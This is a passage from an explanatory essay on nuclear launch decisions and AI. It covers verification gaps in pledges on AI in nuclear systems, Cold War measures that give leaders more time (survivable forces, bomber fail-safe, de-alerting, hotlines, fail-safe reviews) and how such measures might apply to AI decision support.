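In September 2026, Kimball urged Presidents Trump and Xi to use their Washington summit to begin talks on AI in nuclear systems. He wrote that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with China or Russia on nuclear weapons since February, when the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired.

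### Gaps in the promises and ways to check them

A government could keep the narrower promises by leaving the final decision to the president, even if software chose the evidence, rated its reliability and drafted the list of strikes. An officer who forwards a machine's summary without checking it might satisfy even the American wording, which covers "informing" the president. None of the promises guarantees the president a minimum amount of time or an independent source of information. They also barely cover the intelligence and conventional systems through which AI is most likely to affect a nuclear decision. According to the Arms Control Association, there are no agreed definitions or guidelines, and the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce the principle.

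Verification would be hard even with good definitions, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot inspect software. A state that let foreign inspectors examine its command software would show an enemy where to attack it, and could install different software after the inspectors left. Schwartz and Horowitz found that a government would struggle to prove that its retaliation was automatic, and it would be just as hard for the government to prove that it was not.

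Physical barriers are easier to demonstrate than the behaviour of software. Kimball proposes keeping early-warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch systems and banning AI from choosing nuclear targets. Inspectors at a missile base could confirm that a launch requires people to open a safe and turn keys, but they would learn nothing about other bases or what led to the launch order. A ban on AI-assisted targeting would be almost impossible to check from abroad, because a list of targets looks the same whether a person or a machine wrote it.

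Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to give an international group of experts regular reports on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations. Such reports could be false, but other governments could compare them with budgets, contracts and testimony to legislatures. This would not have exposed a secret programme like Perimeter, but it might reduce the exaggerated fears that can make an opponent more ready to fire.

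A country's own auditors could do much more, since they can be given access to secret systems, and a national fail-safe review would be a natural place for the work. Hays recommends independent audits in which testers attack the software and try to mislead it, though he warns that commercial secrecy and excessive classification are obstacles. Auditors could also keep a record of every assessment that used generative AI. They could plant false warnings in exercises and measure how many the officers rejected in the time they would have in a real crisis. Rivals would gain little assurance from results they couldn't see, but a government would still have reason to want them, to reduce its own risk of launching on a false warning.

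## Ways to remove the need for haste

Better software and stricter audits can make a warning more reliable, but the leader who receives it still has only minutes. Cold War strategists mostly looked for ways to give that leader more time. A leader may feel forced to hurry because the missiles or command posts could soon be destroyed, because plans and staff are set up for a quick response, or because nobody knows what the other side is doing. Hurrying is most dangerous when the response can't be undone. No single remedy solves all of these problems.

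### Forces and command posts that outlast an attack

A government has less reason to rush if it will still be able to retaliate after an attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) disputed the common belief that two nuclear arsenals automatically deter each other. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," he wrote. He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate safely and at a bearable cost in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy its target.

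If a weapon has an 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, it has about a 33 per cent chance of clearing all five. A journalist argued that ten obsolete bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers stood at separate sites in very strong shelters, the chance of one surviving was about one in a million.

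The United States spent the next decades trying to overcome these hurdles. It put missiles on submarines, hardened its silos, and from 1961 to 1990 kept a command aircraft in the air at all times with a general on board. But the people who gave the orders remained more vulnerable than the weapons. Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, estimated that 1 to 5 per cent of either superpower's arsenal could disable the other's command system. He thought this gave both governments a powerful incentive to strike first once they believed war was unavoidable.

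According to Hermann, specialists generally agreed that stability would improve if both superpowers trusted their command systems, as well as their weapons, to survive an attack. The American defence budgets for 1985 to 1989 included a major upgrade to command systems. *Managing Nuclear Operations*, a 1987 book edited by Ashton Carter, Steinbruner and Charles Zraket, examines whether the reasonable authorities that deterrence theory assumes would survive. It also discusses how to end a nuclear war before it became an all-out exchange, which would require someone on each side who could still order a ceasefire.

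Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* reports that the most credible assessment of the mid-1980s expected the United States to retaliate massively after a Soviet first strike, though perhaps less coherently than planned. This is more reassuring about deterrence than about whether a president could delay a response. A command system able to deliver one huge attack in its last minutes might not still work a day later, as it would have to if the president meant to wait that long.

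The main difficulty, as Wohlstetter himself saw, is that protecting weapons can make peacetime more dangerous. Missiles on trucks and armed bombers in the air are harder to destroy, but they bring more accidents and looser control. Spreading weapons across more bases is also hard to sustain if each extra base costs far more than the warhead that destroys it. Submarines solve much of this because they can hide without a new base for every few weapons, but control can still be loose, as American submarines had no coded locks on their missiles until the 1990s.

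When missiles look hard to protect, launching them early becomes a tempting alternative. In 1969, opponents of missile defences, including Senator Albert Gore Sr., suggested saving the Minuteman force through launch on warning instead. According to the National Security Archive, the White House wanted to dismiss the idea as "dangerous and irresponsible" because the warning sensors produced so many false reports. Half the initial reports from one type of radar were false.

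### Bombers that turn back without an order

A leader needs much less certainty for a step that can be reversed. In a 1958 memorandum, the Air Force chief of staff described a "Fail Safe" procedure in which bombers would take off on warning but "would not continue to the target unless specifically instructed to do so" (quoted in Berghofer's 2025 study for the European Leadership Network, *Guarding the unthinkable*). The Air Force later called this positive control.

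Calling the bomber procedure "positive control" is confusing because Steinbruner uses that term for the assurance that forces will carry out a valid order. The procedure provides what he calls "negative control", the prevention of unauthorised use.

Ordering bomber crews to turn back unless they are told to continue keeps a radio failure from causing a mistaken attack. Suppose that 100 bombers take off on a false alarm and one loses contact. That bomber would go home, whereas under orders to attack unless recalled, it would fly on and drop its bombs. The drawback is that in a real war, the same failure would make one bomber in 100 wrongly turn back.

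The rule used earlier for interceptors and missiles also shows how much evidence a take-off requires. If getting the bombers away from a real attack does ten times as much good as a needless flight does harm, the crews should take off whenever the alarm has more than about a 9 per cent chance of being true. They should therefore take off on the unconfirmed alarm in the crisis example, which has a 78 per cent chance of being true, but not on the same alarm on a calm day, when the chance is 0.4 per cent.

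An opponent who sees bombers approaching, however, cannot know that they have orders to turn back. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, publicly protested that American bombers had flown towards his country on false alarms. Supporters could reply that the bombers stayed hours from their targets, which left time for an explanation. That answer is fair in peacetime but weaker when both sides are already on alert. The bombers also have to land eventually, and their government may fear being most exposed while they refuel.

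No missile in service is known to have an equivalent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes a Pentagon review that considered devices to destroy American nuclear weapons after launch. The review identified five options, including "active enable" and "active destruct". "Active enable" presumably meant that a weapon would need a further signal in flight, which would be positive control for missiles. An enemy who obtained the codes or jammed the signal could defeat the whole force. Very little is public about what the committee recommended or whether the Pentagon acted on it.

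### A rule against immediate retaliation

A government could also remove the deadline by deciding in advance not to retaliate immediately. Blair proposed that the United States adopt this policy, known as "no immediate second use". The president would not launch on warning or as soon as the first warheads exploded. The surviving leaders would first find out who had attacked, what remained and who was in charge.

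A rule of delay is meant to reduce the pressure that comes from plans and staff. In 2020 Blair wrote that the nuclear forces could steamroll a president into giving a reckless order as easily as a president could steamroll them into obeying one. He thought that the posture, once set in motion, had a momentum of its own. Under a rule of delay, planners would drop the early options and crews would train to survive and wait. An official panel gave another reason for delay in 1970, warning that possibly no president could be sure an attack was under way without confirmation of nuclear explosions, according to the National Security Archive.

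No American president has adopted the proposal to rule out launch on warning. Reagan issued a directive against relying on it but did not forbid it, and McNamara's opposition to it never became a permanent rule. The Soviet Union came closer in practice, if Podvig is right that it planned to retaliate only after an attack.

The most serious objection is that a country that promised to wait a day might lose its ability to respond during that time. Command aircraft run out of fuel, radios fail, and the enemy can attack again. But this is mainly an argument for building a command system that lasts, since a government whose system will fail within the hour already depends on firing early. An attacker would also have to count on no submarine retaliating, and in the earlier deterrence example, a chance of retaliation just above 1 per cent was enough to deter an attack.

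Renouncing early launch gives up the uncertainty that Harold Brown valued, because an enemy who believed the promise would expect to find the missiles in their silos. An enemy who did not believe it would be no more reassured than before. Even then, the change could protect the country from its own mistakes, because officers cannot easily press a president to choose an early launch that nobody has planned or rehearsed.

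### De-alerting and the race to restore readiness

De-alerting means making reversible physical changes that lengthen the time needed to launch a missile, so the delay doesn't depend on a promise to wait. Technicians could pile heavy barriers on silo lids, remove batteries or guidance units, or store the warheads somewhere else. If restoring a missile took 24 hours, nobody could launch it in response to a half-hour warning, whether the warning was real or false.

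Governments have made some nuclear weapons slower to launch. After President Bush took bombers and older Minuteman missiles off alert in September 1991, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that 503 Soviet ICBMs would also come off alert. India and Pakistan reportedly keep the warheads for their land-based missiles separate in peacetime, and a British submarine on patrol normally needs several days' notice to fire. In January 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, but this added almost no time because crews could quickly restore the old targets.

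American officials have mainly objected that both sides might race to restore their missiles in a crisis. Suppose that country A needs 6 hours to put its batteries back, country B needs 24 hours to fetch its warheads, and each notices the other's work after 2 hours. The country that begins first gains

lead = time until the other side notices + other side's restoration time − own restoration time

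If A starts preparing its missiles first, it is ready after 6 hours and B after 26, so for 20 hours only A can fire its missiles. If B starts first, A notices after 2 hours and is ready after 8, which is still 16 hours before B.

| Arrangement | A begins | B begins |
|---|---|---|
| A needs 6 hours, B needs 24; each notices after 2 hours | A ready 20 hours ahead | A ready 16 hours ahead |
| Both need 24 hours; each notices after 2 hours | A ready 2 hours ahead | B ready 2 hours ahead |
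| Both need 24 hours; inspectors report within 15 minutes | A ready 15 minutes ahead | B ready 15 minutes ahead |

The unequal arrangement is dangerous for B. If its leaders wait, they may fall 20 hours behind, and if they begin, they invite A to attack before they finish. They would therefore want to hide their preparations or start at the first hint of trouble. Secrecy would be hard to maintain. Steinbruner notes that the officials who ordered the American alert of 1973 meant it as a signal to Moscow and wrongly thought they could keep it secret from the public.

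Equal restoration times and good inspection shrink the lead but do not quite remove the need for haste. With inspectors in place, the second country is ready 15 minutes after the first. If the first country fires at once and its missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, the second has 15 minutes left to launch on warning, and both countries would again be under time pressure.

A state does not need to race to rearm if it has a reserve that an attacker cannot find. If state B also has a submarine at sea that can make its missiles ready to launch in 24 hours, state A can use its lead to destroy every silo and warhead depot, but the submarine can still retaliate. B therefore has no reason to rush, and A gains little by starting to rearm first. The worst design stores all the warheads in a few depots, where an attacker could destroy the entire force with a few weapons.

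Inspectors cannot visit submarines on patrol without revealing the submarines' position. One proposal is to keep them so far from the adversary that they would have to sail for some time before they could fire. A government can also make changes that outsiders cannot see, such as removing early launch from its crews' checklists. Such changes would not reassure anyone, though the government could reverse them without visibly starting a race to restore readiness.

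Supporters can also reply that even a bad race to restore readiness takes hours, during which leaders can talk, whereas a launch on warning takes minutes. Whether this settles the argument depends on how often each danger arises. If de-alerting prevents a one-in-1,000 annual risk of a mistaken launch, and a severe crisis occurs once every 20 years, de-alerting is safer unless the race would cause war in more than 2 per cent of such crises. Nobody knows either risk. Critics who regard false alarms as well controlled will put the risk of a mistaken launch very low, and supporters who trust hidden submarines will say the same of the risk that a race causes war.

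### Giving up silo missiles

Retiring silo missiles removes the pressure to launch them before an attack destroys them. Nitze's option of moving "entirely to sea" would have done this, and France took a similar course in 1996, when it retired its 18 silo missiles but kept its submarines and aircraft. William Perry, the former Secretary of Defense, later argued that the United States should retire its ICBMs too, mainly because a false alarm might lead a president to launch them.

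The United States is instead replacing its silo missiles, submarines and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* puts the cost of modernising the strategic forces at at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years.

Defenders of the silos say the silos make a disarming attack too large to attempt. An enemy who aimed two warheads at each of 400 missiles would need 800 for the missiles alone. Without the silos, a much smaller attack could destroy the bomber bases and the submarines in port. The silos are also insurance in case an enemy learns to find submarines at sea.

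The first point is strong, but it does not depend on a quick launch. An attacker would have to use two warheads on each silo whether or not its missile could fire within a minute, so a government could keep the silos for this purpose and still de-alert the missiles.

A stronger argument for keeping silo missiles ready to launch quickly is that they insure against the loss of the submarines. If an enemy could find the submarines, the surviving silo missiles might matter a great deal, and so would the time needed to launch them. A country could make its missiles slower to launch now and plan to reverse the change if the submarines became vulnerable, but it would then face the race described above without its best protection. Political leaders might also feel weaker in a crisis if they knew that part of their force was easy to destroy. American officials raised this concern in 1971, according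 to the National Security Archive.

### Direct communication

Some haste comes from not knowing what the other side is doing. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, so in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. The "hotline" carried written messages rather than speech, which gave each side time to translate and think. President Johnson used it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967 to explain that American aircraft in the eastern Mediterranean were on their way to help the *Liberty*, an American ship that Israeli forces had attacked. Soviet officers might otherwise have mistaken the flights for American intervention in the war.

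In an agreement of September 1971, the two sides promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. They also promised to report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war, and to give notice of test launches beyond their territory in the other's direction. In 1976, they made further arrangements for sending these messages. In 1987, the two governments agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow. Staff at the centres exchange routine notices, including notices of missile launches, while leaders use the hotline for urgent talks.

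Routine launch notices may be the most useful measure here for warning officers, because they can explain a launch before anyone sees it. But a notice helps only if it reaches the people watching the screens, and Norway's notice in 1995 did not reach them.

A message sent during an apparent attack is much less useful, because an attacker would also deny attacking. Suppose that after the crisis alarm described earlier, which has a 78 per cent chance of being real, the other leader says that nothing has been launched. If an innocent leader would say so 99 per cent of the time and an attacker 90 per cent of the time, the chance that the attack is real falls only to about 76 per cent, whereas waiting half an hour would settle the matter.

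Direct communication therefore works best alongside remedies that let a leader wait. Such communication can also add evidence if officers share sensor data instead of assurances. In 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow for exchanging early-warning data, but it never opened. Even if it had, each side would have wondered whether the other was withholding data in a real attack.

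### Fail-safe reviews

A country can look for weaknesses in its own system without waiting for an agreement. A fail-safe review examines weapons, command systems and procedures for ways someone might use a nuclear weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. According to Berghofer, the United States is the only nuclear-armed state known to have done comprehensive reviews of this kind.

Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney set up the first failsafe review in 1990, with strong support from Senator Sam Nunn. The former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick chaired the committee, which had to consider both sides of the always/never dilemma. According to NTI, it took briefings from outside authorities, had teams look for faults in its work, and recorded dissenting views. It finished in 1992. In *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (2024), Andreasen, who worked on arms control at the White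 House in the 1990s, counts more than 50 resulting steps against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use.

The committee's experts studied coded locks for all nuclear weapons at sea, and the clearest result was that the Navy had added coded control devices to its missile submarines by 1996 or 1997. The Pentagon also clarified some procedures for Emergency Action Messages. The committee's other proposals included better standards for personnel, multilateral crisis communications and talks with Russia on launch warning. Some of these had already appeared in a Pentagon paper of November 1991, while the review was still under way, so it is hard to say how much the committee changed.

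Coded locks improve safety by guarding against a rogue crew, but they do not give the president more time. A fail-safe review could go further. Andreasen's possible safeguards include a no-first-use policy, changes to the mix of forces and limits on the president's sole authority. Whether a review considers these depends on its mandate, and a defence ministry may prefer a mandate that excludes changes to its nuclear posture.

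Congress required a second review in the defence act for 2022, citing new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare. The Pentagon planned to include the systems that detect and assess an attack. According to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*, the review ended in 2024 and Congress received a briefing. In October 2025, Berghofer assumed that the briefing had not taken place. The briefing may have come after Berghofer wrote. Otherwise, NTI's account is more likely to be right, because NTI had worked with Congress on the mandate and states the briefing as a fact. The government has published neither the findings nor a plan for carrying them out.

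Other countries have comparable arrangements under different names. Berghofer cites France, whose defence code sets out a system of "governmental control" that separates the people responsible for security from those who would carry out an order, and French officials report to parliament on this system. She found no single document of this kind in Britain.

In March 2020 Nunn proposed that every nuclear-armed state conduct a review, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. The European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use*, a joint statement from February 2026, repeated the call and warned about the use of artificial intelligence in attack warning, threat assessment and decisions. Its signatories, who include a former commander of India's nuclear forces and a former head of Pakistan's army, argue that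 such reviews need no negotiation, treaty or verification.

Rivals would still learn nothing from a secret review. Berghofer's answer is to publish the procedures and oversight arrangements while keeping the weaknesses secret.

### Applying the remedies to AI

Remedies that give a president more time protect against mistakes by both software and people, because a president who can wait for explosions or further evidence does not have to trust the first report. Kimball therefore combines his proposals on AI with steps away from postures of prompt retaliation. But AI could also weaken the best of these remedies by helping an enemy track hidden forces, a danger that both Shanahan and the Federation of American Scientists memo raise.

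Kimball's "firebreaks" are a rough counterpart to positive control. They are automated barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. Under positive control, a bomber crew turns back unless it receives a further order, and a program could likewise stop until a person acted. Firebreaks suit software that sends commands but are much less useful against software that gives advice, because a misleading summary can influence a president without triggering any action a barrier could block. Coded locks have the same weakness, since a president who believes the summary will give a valid order.

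The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that decision-makers should never rely solely on AI for information and should always be able to compare its conclusions with independent sources. The rule that two kinds of sensor must agree applies the same principle. These checks would fail if one program processed the data from both sensors, or if the supposedly independent analyst had used the same AI model.

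Fail-safe reviews would have to change more. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for reviews that cover AI throughout the nuclear enterprise, including intelligence and targeting. It warned that reviewers may no longer be able to assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, or that engineers can test a technology adequately. An AI system is harder to inspect than a lock was in 1992, because its behaviour can change with the wording of a question.

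The memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes a common method for judging these risks before the Pentagon adopts a tool. Evaluators would measure how often a model produces fabricated information, using data close to what it would handle in service. They would attack the software to see whether an enemy could corrupt it, and test it with its operators when they were tired, distracted or under pressure. The memo would apply stricter oversight to warning and decision support than to less dangerous work, such as modelling how warheads age. These tests would not give officers more time before a missile arrives, but they could show a government which tools officers should not use when they have only minutes to check the answer.
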